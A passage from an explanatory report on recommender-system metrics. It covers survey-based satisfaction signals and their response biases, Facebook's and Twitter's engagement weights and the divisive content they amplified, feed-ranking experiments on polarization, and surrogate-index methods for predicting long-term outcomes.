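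Whether the reward multiplies watch time by satisfaction or adds the two can change which video ranks higher. Suppose video A would hold a user for 20 minutes with a satisfaction score of 0.2, and video B for 6 minutes with a score of 0.9. Multiplication gives A a reward of 4 and B a reward of 5.4. With addition, B ranks higher only if a full point of satisfaction is worth more than 20 minutes of viewing.

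Only about one engagement signal in thousands comes with a survey answer, so the network has an extra output that predicts the missing ratings. In live tests against a version that rewarded only engagement, the new reward produced more satisfying experiences and fewer unsatisfying ones. Likes also rose, and dislikes and dismissals fell, although the reward did not include them. These changes make it less likely that the system had only learned to score well on its own rating model.

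The sum R adds up a series of early judgements, so it does not measure long-term value even though it covers a user's later interactions. If a video gives bad advice that the viewer follows for three months, the harm lowers R only if it somehow lowers the ratings of later videos, and by then the discount will have reduced the weight of those ratings.

### Who answers

About 2% of people respond to Google's satisfaction surveys. Kuaishou shows its survey question on about 0.5% of views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questions, so at most one view in 10,000 has an answer (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*).

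Survey answers are so few that behavioural data would outweigh them in ordinary training. Li and colleagues therefore reserve a small set of parameters in the ranking model for these answers. They then adapt direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on human choices, to raise the score of an item that satisfied a user relative to one that did not. A reference model limits how far the scores can move. They report consistent gains in satisfaction in live tests.

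Survey answers are rare, but at Kuaishou's rates a billion views would still yield up to 100,000 of them. Correcting for who answers is harder. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) found in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* that response rates rose with the ratings people gave. A model trained on the raw answers will therefore tend to overestimate satisfaction, particularly among people who seldom respond.

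Their remedy is inverse propensity weighting. A second model predicts the probability that a given user will answer about a given item, and each answer gets a weight of one divided by that probability. Suppose a platform surveys 10,000 regular viewers and 10,000 occasional ones. Of the regulars, 3% answer, and 80% of those are satisfied. Of the occasional viewers, 1% answer, and 50% of those are satisfied. Satisfaction is 72.5% (290 of 400) in the raw answers and 65% after weighting each group back to its full size.

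But suppose that within each group, satisfied viewers are twice as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones. Then only two-thirds of the regulars and one-third of the occasional viewers are really satisfied, or 50% overall. The weights cannot correct this, because they depend on what the platform knows about a viewer and a video, which does not include the opinions of people who don't answer. The researchers also capped the weights to keep a few rare answers from dominating, which makes the correction less complete. In a live test, the correction still made dissatisfying experiences less common overall, and the improvement was greater among users who seldom answer.

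Randomized experiments do not remove the problem, as *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out. Suppose 60% of users are satisfied with both the old and the new version of an app. In the old version, 3% of satisfied users and 1% of dissatisfied users answer the survey, so 82% of answers are positive. The new version has a longer survey, and the response rate falls to 0.5% among dissatisfied users but stays at 3% among satisfied users. The share of positive answers rises to 90%, although satisfaction is the same.

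Bergen and Shaw describe more deliberate distortions. Loyal fans tend to give a star's videos glowing survey answers, and groups of viewers sometimes coordinate to submit negative ones. Random sampling limits these campaigns because their members cannot choose when they get a survey. It does not remove the bias from fans' answers, because fans make up much of the audience the platform samples.

When a survey appears also affects who can answer it. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. The rule is meant to ensure that answers rest on real viewing experience, but it excludes many people who disliked a video enough to swipe it away at once. Li and colleagues also validated the survey by showing that satisfied users engaged more than usual with a video and dissatisfied users less. This suggests that people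 answer sensibly, but it cannot show that the survey is right in the cases that justify having one, where answers and behaviour disagree.

### Asking whether a video matches a user's interests

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook uses survey answers to rank short videos. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, Meta asks users "To what extent does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale. It weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response, reduces them to two categories and trains a small model to predict them. Meta uses the predictions to give some videos a modest boost, demote others and help the earlier retrieval step find candidates.

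Meta compared this model with the rules it had previously used to infer interest. Users agreed with 48.3% of the matches identified by the old rules and 63.2% of those identified by the new model. The share of real matches identified rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and the share of all videos classified correctly rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

Together these figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the evaluation were real matches. Labelling every video a non-match would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than Meta's old rules. The survey results showed a serious weakness in how Meta inferred interest from behaviour. The new model is clearly better, although more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not real matches.

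In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Meta had trained the model to predict these ratings, so we would expect this result if the predictions worked at all. Total engagement also rose by 5.2%, and Meta reports better retention. Meta doesn't say how long the test ran or give any margins of error.

### Asking whether users will return

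Other researchers at Meta changed the survey question to try to get a signal closer to long-term outcomes. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked people immediately after a video how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts of the same kind. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. The survey appeared at random positions in the feed, including after videos people had skipped. To correct for non-response, they weighted the answers so that respondents resembled the wider sample in age, region, activity and time on the platform.

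They then tested whether the answers helped to predict who would come back and watch more than a minimal amount of recommended video the next day. The baseline model already had 28 days of each user's history, that day's activity, likes and other interactions, and details of the video and the user. Separate groups of users answered two other questions, whether the video was worth their time and whether it matched their interests. The table gives accuracy and AUC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random user who returned above a random user who did not:

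| Information in the model | Accuracy | AUC | AUC for users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Baseline + intention to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Baseline + worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Baseline + match with interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. Among users with little history, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted probability of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

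However, the answer may reflect the person's habits more than the video. Someone who opens the app every evening can truthfully say they are likely to return, whatever they have just watched. The baseline partly accounts for such habits through each user's history. But the answers helped most for users with little history, as we would expect if the answers supplied information about habits that the model lacked. If so, they would predict return well without showing which videos cause it.

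In one of Meta's two studies, Bakhshi and colleagues found that answers to a question about interests did not significantly improve the prediction of next-day return. In the other, the Reels team used answers to a question with the same wording to change the ranking, and reported that retention improved. These results are compatible, because a ranking based on such answers can make more people return even if a person's answer does not help predict whether that person will return.

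Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a user intended to return for more videos like a given one. Videos with a predicted probability above 0.76 got a fixed boost, and those below 0.38 got a penalty that grew as the probability fell. Videos in between got no adjustment. They set the lower threshold so that 60% of the demotions would be correct, which means about 40% would affect videos the viewer wanted more of. Only an experiment can test the effect of this ranking.

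Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points. That is about one extra session for every 3,300, and the true effect could be close to zero. Complaints fell much more clearly, with reported content down 1.36%, negative feedback down about 1.5% and "not interested" responses down 2.6%. The new ranking evidently showed people fewer videos they disliked, but these results provide little evidence of a lasting effect on their use of the platform.

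The preprint presented the measure as capturing "longer term user intentions". In the peer-reviewed conference version, published in May 2026, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) refer instead to "short-horizon retention outcomes", which more fairly describes next-day returns and a two-week test. The preprint's comparison of the three questions also contains an error, a correlation of 0.63 that lies outside its reported confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.75.

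### Predicted answers

All these systems almost always rank videos using predicted survey answers, because hardly anyone has answered a survey about any given video. The predictions are based largely on user behaviour. Meta's Reels model takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs, and the model that predicts whether users intend to return uses predicted engagement, past activity and details of the video.

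This limits what surveys can contribute. Bakhshi and colleagues emphasize that people's answers share little information with any single engagement signal, which is a good reason to survey them. But a model that sees mainly behaviour cannot predict any part of an answer that behaviour doesn't reveal. It can still learn which combinations of behaviour go with satisfaction. For example, a long view followed by a share may predict a high rating, while a long view followed by closing the app may not. The improvement on Reels suggests that learning these combinations helps considerably.

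Training a model to predict survey answers also leaves room for proxy exploitation. Suppose the model can't distinguish two kinds of video, but 90% of viewers are satisfied with one and 50% with the other. If they are equally common, the model predicts 70% for both. Creators who can make the worse kind more cheaply have an incentive to do so, because the ranking rewards both kinds equally. As the worse kind spreads, satisfaction falls in new surveys, and retraining lowers the prediction for both kinds. Creators of the better kind then lose some of their audience too, until the model gets a feature that separates the two.

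YouTube's held-back survey answers would not reveal this in advance. They test the model only on videos people are watching now and on viewers who choose to respond, not on videos that creators have yet to make.

### What viewers do not know when they answer

Platforms survey viewers soon after they watch. Kuaishou asks during the video and Meta just after it, while YouTube's 2017 survey asked about videos from the past week. Li and colleagues regard this immediacy as a strength, because people report their experience while it is fresh. That makes sense for videos meant to entertain, but less so when viewers intend to act on what they hear. For example, YouTube lists the claim that orange juice can cure cancer as misinformation. A patient who believes a video making that claim might give it five stars that evening and feel very differently a year later, when the platform is unlikely to ask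 about it again.

Asking people whether they will return provides a forecast without waiting for the outcome, but it does not solve this problem because people are forecasting only their own use of the app. For example, someone can correctly predict that they will return tomorrow for more videos about orange juice.

YouTube acknowledges on its blog that someone may report being very satisfied with videos claiming that "the Earth is flat", and says that it still does not want to recommend them. Goodrow had also said that viewers can be satisfied by false videos, in a 2017 interview carried by Arab News. His example was videos that call the moon landing a hoax. If a viewer rated one among the best of the week, YouTube would recommend it and similar videos more widely. Goodrow said he would love it if the satisfaction signal pushed such videos down, but that "people will report satisfaction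 on quite a variety of things".

The company also says its surveys show that content close to breaking its rules satisfies only a very small portion of viewers. That may be true, but it is little protection in a personalized system, because the model predicts each viewer's own survey answer and can recommend the videos to the few who would be satisfied.

YouTube therefore overrides the satisfaction signal. Human evaluators, helped by experts such as doctors on medical topics, assess whether videos are inaccurate, deceptive or potentially harmful. Models trained on these assessments classify videos across the site, and the ranking demotes those classified as "borderline". After YouTube introduced these demotions in 2019, US watch time fell by 70% for borderline videos recommended from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. This drop shows that the demotions worked as intended, but not whether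 the evaluators judged each video correctly.

Surveying viewers later would help with only some of these videos. The patient who trusted orange juice will probably find out that it did not work. Someone who believes that the Earth is flat may never suffer a consequence that corrects the belief, and could give the video the same five stars ten years later.

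## Weighted interactions at Facebook and Twitter, 2018 to 2026

While YouTube was adding survey answers to its ranking, Facebook kept ranking by behaviour but changed how much each kind counted. In January 2018, Mosseri announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that the News Feed would favour posts likely to start conversations and put friends and family ahead of publishers and businesses. One of his examples was a friend asking for travel recommendations. Facebook called such exchanges "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

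Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, justified the change as good for users' well-being. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media, notably video, was not as good for people as interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, reported that the company also had another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

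More comments aren't necessarily better for people, even if talking to friends is better for them than watching videos, because an argument with a stranger produces comments just as advice to a friend does. Mosseri anticipated a crude version of this problem and said that Facebook would keep demoting "engagement-bait", meaning posts that goad people into commenting. But posts can also draw comments by making people angry, without asking for comments.

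### The points

Hagey and Horwitz describe an internal point system in which a like was worth one point. An emoji reaction, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation was worth five, and a significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP was worth thirty. Multipliers adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

In an invented example, post A is a friend's holiday photo and post B is an attack on a politician. The table uses these points as the weights and leaves out the multipliers:

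| Interaction | Points | Chance, post A | Expected points, A | Chance, post B | Expected points, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 20% | 0.20 | 4% | 0.04 |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 2% | 0.10 | 4% | 0.20 |
| Reshare without text | 5 | 0.2% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Significant comment | 30 | 0.5% | 0.15 | 2% | 0.60 |
| Total | | | 0.46 | | 0.94 |

If every interaction counted equally, A would rank first, with 0.227 to B's 0.12. Under Facebook's point system, B scores twice as much as A. Most of B's lead comes from comments, so it would stay ahead even if Facebook gave no credit for angry reactions. A would return to first place if the multipliers made interactions between friends count slightly more than twice as much as those between strangers. The actual feed was far more complicated, with more than 10,000 variables, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

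Some of these weights were older than MSI. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, found that reactions, including the angry face, had counted five times as much as likes since 2017. CNN reported that Facebook built the first version of MSI in just over a month. It also quoted an internal note in which the writer asked how rigorous research could determine the weight of a like relative to a comment in that time. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that a significant amount of research had gone into MSI and that the company had tested several versions before launch.

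### What the points rewarded

The change worked by Facebook's own measures. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but tests in August 2018 showed that the decline in comments had slowed and that the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

However, when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many said that their feeds had got worse. In the autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the ranking favoured divisive material. A BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti had a commercial reason to complain, since BuzzFeed's traffic had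 fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously, and internal researchers found misinformation, toxicity and violent content to be "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

Political parties said the new ranking had changed what they posted. Facebook researchers wrote in an internal report of April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from half to 80% because of the ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Parties have reason to blame Facebook for their own tone, but admitting that they made their posts nastier may not win them sympathy. A security firm also found that insults and threats on public political pages in Spain rose by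 43% in 15 months. This is weaker evidence, because those months followed violent clashes over Catalan separatism, which could explain the rise without any change in ranking. Nieman Lab (2021) refers to a 2019 report that the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns.

Facebook therefore had warnings from its own surveys within months, but it took about two years to make the first substantial cut that the documents record. Data scientists had identified a component called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's rank if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Early tests showed that reducing this component slowed the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook reduced it for civic and health topics.

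Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed extending the cut to other topics. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the change but would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI, the metric it was meant to repair. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied to the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, because partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the staff had claimed only that the formula rewarded anger and that publishers and parties had noticed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding this when he said that people exploit any optimization and that a separate team works to limit the damage. A spokeswoman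 told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because earlier rankings had also used likes, comments and shares. In the example above, however, the ranking depends on how those signals are weighted.

### Replies on Twitter

Twitter published ranking code in 2023, which let outsiders see some of its weights. Smitha Milli and colleagues report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April of that year the ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Predicted replies counted up to 27 times as much as predicted likes, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. (Twitter became X in July 2023.) Facebook weighted significant comments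 over likes by almost the same ratio.

With weights like these, a rare action can dominate a score. In Epstein and colleagues' data, replies made up 6.8% of users' likes, reposts and replies. If the rest were all likes, replies would account for about two-thirds of the weighted total.

The researchers then asked whether people reply to things they value. In autumn 2024 they collected the feeds of 715 American users and used a language model to label the values each post expressed, such as tradition or caring for others. They compared these with the values the users said they held, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orderings) to 1 (identical orderings). The average correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts that people followed and −0.15 for the values that X's ranking amplified from among those posts.

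Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. This is what we would expect if people often reply to object. If so, a system that treats a reply as strong approval would show them more posts they object to. But the researchers logged only 961 labelled actions, which implies about 65 replies. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the mechanism with an experiment. In their replication, the correlation for amplified values was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive, at 0.04, for Republicans.

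Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that ranking systems go wrong because they favour fast, emotional reactions, which are the easiest to predict. Replies fit this account poorly, because writing one takes more effort than tapping "like", yet likes were the better guide to what people valued. Facebook's point system had also moved weight from the quickest response to slower ones.

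### The audit of Twitter's feed

Milli and colleagues' audit, run in February 2023 and published in PNAS Nexus in 2025, provides the fullest evidence of what Twitter's weights did to a feed. They recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets of each person's engagement-ranked feed while an overlay hid them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

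The table gives the difference between the two feeds, in standard deviations of the chronological one:

| Measure | Engagement feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Sadness expressed / felt | +0.22 / +0.09 |
| Anxiety expressed / felt | +0.23 / +0.12 |
| Happiness felt | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
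| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of own out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of own in-group | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a normal distribution, a difference of 0.47 would mean that a random tweet from the engagement feed was angrier than a random one from the chronological feed about 63% of the time. For political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75. The researchers had preregistered these measures, and labels from GPT-4 gave similar results.

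Overall, users wanted the tweets in their engagement feed slightly more than those in a chronological feed. The only exception was politics, where they said they wanted the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking less. The ranking was therefore not giving users what they asked for when it showed them angrier political tweets.

The feed that Milli and colleagues simulated from users' stated preferences was calmer, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed became less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with the engagement feed. Asking people what they want may therefore produce a calmer feed in which more of the posts match their views.

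A variant avoided much of this by still ranking tweets by stated preference but breaking ties in favour of less hostile ones. It reduced attacks on out-groups without increasing the share of congenial content. Both versions drew on the same small pool of tweets, about half of which engagement ranking had selected. A platform could search a much larger pool and might find civil posts from opponents that people would welcome.

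The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because Twitter's ranking had already influenced which accounts people followed and probably what those accounts posted. The audit may therefore understate the ranking's total effect. However, the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated single tweets at one point in time, and a tweet that made them feel worse about the other party may not have had a lasting effect.

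### The election experiments of 2020

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested longer exposure in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. Their experiment, conducted in cooperation with Meta, is the one described earlier in which chronological feeds cut the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. They detected no change in polarization or political attitudes over three months of the 2020 US election campaign. Related experiments on Facebook that removed reshares or demoted like-minded sources also left attitudes unchanged.

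A chronological feed removes engagement ranking, but it also changes the mix of content people see. Guess and colleagues report that people given a chronological feed saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both Facebook and Instagram, and less uncivil content on Facebook. The effects of some of these changes could have offset each other.

The null result is good evidence against large, quick effects. In particular, ranking probably doesn't sustain people's hostility from week to week, since the hostility would then have faded soon after the ranking stopped. But the result is only weak evidence against effects that build up slowly. Political scientists often measure affective polarization, or dislike of the other side, by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards each party from 0 to 100 and taking the difference. In the United States this gap has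 widened by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades. Even if feed ranking had caused the whole increase, which nobody seriously claims, stopping it for three months would prevent an average rise of only 0.15 points.

For comparison, one of the largest field experiments since then, with over 9,000 participants, found an effect of 1.5 points that was barely statistically significant. Detecting an effect a tenth as large with the same confidence would take about a hundred times as many people. If the effect builds up over time, a longer experiment would help more than a bigger one, because the same trend would amount to 3 points after five years.

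An experiment can also miss a real effect of turning an algorithm on if it only tests turning it off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on policy and current events. Those who switched the other way hardly moved, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out an equal shift back.

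The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changes whom people follow. In the group that switched it on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not make people unfollow anyone, so their chronological feeds still showed posts from accounts it had led them to follow. If the same was true on Facebook, years of recommendations had already shaped the 2020 participants' lists of friends and pages, and switching to a chronological feed could not undo that.

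People who had chosen the chronological feed may respond differently to political content from people who had kept the default, which weakens the comparison. Weighting the two groups to match on age, education and similar characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the researchers did not measure traits such as a desire for control. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on affective polarization in either direction. The University of St.Gallen, where one of them works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift.

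### Re-ranking experiments since 2024

Researchers outside the platforms have also begun to test rankings that no platform offers, using browser extensions to rearrange feeds before people see them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this for 1,256 X users over ten days of the 2024 campaign in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024). A language model identified posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them in the feed. The effect on the warmth gap was about 2.1 points, more than three years of change at the national rate. Demoting these posts did not reduce how much people liked and shared. Changing how a feed ranks hostile posts can therefore affect polarization within days, but a ten-day experiment cannot show whether the effect lasts.

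Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the larger and longer test mentioned above. They divided 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers into six groups for up to six months around the same election. One group kept each platform's own ranking. The other five got alternatives that variously promoted constructive posts, demoted toxic ones, showed political posts that were likely to appeal to both parties or that defied partisan stereotypes, or added news from credible sources.

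Across the five alternatives, the warmth gap narrowed by 1.5 points, and an index of polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Two of the five had significant effects individually: adding news, and promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones. All five estimates were in the same direction, but they are not independent evidence, because the researchers compared all of them with the same control group. The researchers had also registered ten main outcomes. If none of the alternatives had any effect and the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The similar finding by Piccardi and colleagues makes a fluke less likely.

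Active use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. If X had tuned its ranking perfectly for time spent, an outsider's change should not have increased use. Platforms may therefore be able to reduce hostility somewhat without losing use. However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, especially those who saw added news or posts that defied stereotypes. These two rankings also added posts from accounts users had not chosen to follow. Polarization fell while reported experiences worsened, so a change that may be good for a country does not necessarily increase true user value.

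Stray and colleagues think their experiment lasted long enough for users to finish adjusting, which usually takes about three months. Creators had no reason to adjust, because almost everyone else's feed stayed the same. The researchers expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization further, since journalists and politicians would have an incentive to write more constructively. The Polish party's behaviour suggests they would respond. But they would be responding to a classifier's score, and a party that learned to post negative content to get comments could also learn to phrase its attacks in the language of compassion and personal stories.

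## Predicting the slow outcome from early signals, 2015 to 2026

Stray and colleagues ran their alternative rankings for up to six months, which platforms can rarely do for a single change. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. It reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, and some run over 100,000. A typical experiment lasts three days to three months, but a company may want to know how a change will affect the number of daily users in six months. Many companies therefore use a surrogate, an early measurement from which they statistically predict the effect on a delayed outcome.

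### The surrogate index

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. Cancer trials often measure tumour size because it takes years to learn how long patients survive. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine several early measurements into one prediction. Their method needs two sets of data. An experiment shows how a change affects the early measurements S but ends before the outcome Y arrives. Separate records contain both S and Y, but do not show who received the change. From these records, the analyst estimates the average outcome for people with given early measurements and background characteristics X:

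μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is the surrogate index. The analyst computes it for everyone in the experiment, and the difference between the two groups' averages is the predicted long-term effect.

Suppose an app's records show that 60% of users with at least three sessions in their first week are still active after 90 days, compared with 40% of other users. A redesign raises the share of users with at least three sessions from 50% to 55%. Predicted 90-day retention rises from 0.50 × 60% + 0.50 × 40% = 50% to 0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 40% = 51%. The team can estimate this gain of one percentage point after a week instead of waiting 90 days.

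This estimate is right only if the redesign affects retention entirely through early sessions. Athey and colleagues call this the surrogacy assumption. Among people with the same early measurements and background, those who got the redesign must have the same average retention as those who did not.

Now suppose the redesign added reminders, which brought 5% of users back for a third session without making them like the app more. These users still stay at a rate of 40%, so overall retention remains 50%. Among users with three sessions, retention is 60% in the old version and (50 × 60% + 5 × 40%)/55 = 58% in the new one. A team could find this gap by waiting 90 days, but not by relying on the index, because the experiment would have no retention data and the team's records would not cover the redesign.

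Using more early measurements can make the assumption more plausible. But *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the method can fail even if a change affects the outcome only through those measurements, because something else may influence both them and the outcome. Suppose half of the app's users have plenty of free time. Of these, 80% have three early sessions and two-thirds stay. Of the busy half, 20% have three early sessions and one-third stay. Retention is then 60% among users with three early sessions and 40% among the rest, as above, although sessions have no effect on retention. Any change that gets people to open the app more often will appear to improve retention, even if it gives nobody more free time and so leaves retention the same.

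If the extra sessions also annoy people, retention will fall while the index predicts a gain. When the predicted long-term effect has the wrong sign like this, statisticians call it the surrogate paradox.

The method also assumes comparability, meaning that the relationship between S and Y in the records holds for the people in the experiment. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) treats both assumptions as claims that this relationship stays the same, with or without the change for surrogacy and across the two datasets for comparability.

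Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California, which had nine years of data from four places. They set aside the long-term outcomes in Riverside and the records of who had received training in the other three places, then tried to predict the training's long-term effect in Riverside. Six quarters of data gave an estimate close to the measured effect on employment, with a 35% smaller standard error. The extra precision depends on the method's assumptions. If those assumptions fail, the index can give a precise but wrong estimate, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that its confidence interval does not account for this risk.

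*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a commercial test in which the effect estimated with a surrogate index closely matched the effect measured with 18 months of revenue. A targeting policy trained directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy. The policy trained on the index performed similarly to one trained on the true outcome, although this comparison had little statistical power.

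### Ads that people learn to ignore

A search engine can raise its revenue immediately by showing more ads. But the additional ads tend to be worse, and people who see bad ads learn to ignore ads in general. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) developed a way to measure this learning at Google. They call it "ads blindness" and its opposite "ads sightedness". An ordinary A/B test mixes the immediate effect of extra ads with the effect of learning. To separate them, an experimenter can show both groups the same ads after the test. Any remaining difference in how often they click must come from what they learned during the test.

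According to Sigerson and colleagues, Google found that the effects of changing the number of ads follow a simple exponential curve, steep at first and then levelling off. For example, extra ads might raise revenue by 5% immediately, but reduce clicks by 8% × (1 − e^(−t/60)) after t days as users learn to ignore ads. A two-week test would favour the change because revenue would still be about 3% higher, but the gain would disappear around day 54, and in the long run revenue would be about 3% lower.

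The learning depended on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked, including their relevance and the quality of the pages they led to, according to Google's summary, *Focus on the Long-Term*. Google used these results to build a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term measurements. Google also halved the number of ads it showed on mobile devices, according to Greg Linden's blog post *Focus on the Long-term* (2022).

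Google's model is based on experiments that changed the ads and tracked what people did, so differences in people's free time or habits cannot explain the relationship. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music-streaming service, methods based only on observational data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect of ads, sometimes with the wrong sign. Effects after a year could also be more than double those after two months. Sigerson and colleagues point out that a permanent change keeps affecting users after the early measurements end, which violates the surrogacy assumption.

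Google's interests and its users' interests coincided here because bad ads eventually led people to click on fewer ads. If people had kept clicking on bad ads, the same method would have supported showing more of them.

### Predicting the outcome for a new item

Platforms have to predict outcomes for individual items, many of them new, as well as for changes to the whole system. Mann and colleagues split this prediction into two parts:

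P(y | x) = Σ P(y | z) · P(z | x), summed over the values of z

Here x is the item (and the user), z is the proxy and y is the outcome. For an ebook, z might be how much of it a customer has read after a day, and y whether the customer finishes it within 90 days. The system can update P(z | x) every day, but it has to wait for outcomes to update P(y | z). Because P(y | z) does not depend on the book, the system can apply what it has learned from older books to new ones.

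This is the surrogacy assumption again, applied to items. It says that once we know how much of a book someone has read, knowing which book it is doesn't improve the prediction. If that is true, the proxy greatly reduces the error that delay adds. Mann and colleagues measure this error as regret, the extra prediction error compared with the best possible predictor. With N items and a delay of D predictions, their bound on regret grows roughly with D + N, while without the proxy regret can grow with D × N. For 100 items and a delay of 1,000 predictions, these are 1,100 and 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The comparison is for a worst case, in which the system may have to make many predictions in a row about the same new item.

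The book usually matters, since a gripping thriller and a dense history can have the same early reading but different completion rates. Mann and colleagues therefore added a correction for each item. They tested the methods on the software site GitHub, using the number of updates a project received in its first week to predict whether it would receive at least three in three weeks. When they suddenly switched from quiet projects to busy ones, both versions that used the proxy recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than the method without it. In data from an online marketplace with a stable set of items, the uncorrected version did worse than ignoring the proxy, and the correction removed most of that disadvantage. However, the system learns the correction from delayed outcomes, so the correction is least useful when an item is new.

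### Spotify's impatient bandits

Spotify measures a new podcast's "stickiness" by how many days a listener plays it in the 59 days after discovering it. The median show in its data averaged 3.4 days. Zhang and colleagues observe that this outcome becomes more predictable each day, so the system does not have to either rely on a day-two proxy or wait two months.

Their system uses a Bayesian filter, which starts with a belief about a new show, based on how earlier shows developed, and revises it as listening data arrive. With a single early measurement, the update is

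new estimate = old estimate + K · (observed early listening − expected early listening)

K = C/(B + v/M)

where B is the variance of early listening between shows, C is its covariance with total listening, v is the variance between listeners and M is the number of listeners. The full filter does the same with a vector of daily measurements.

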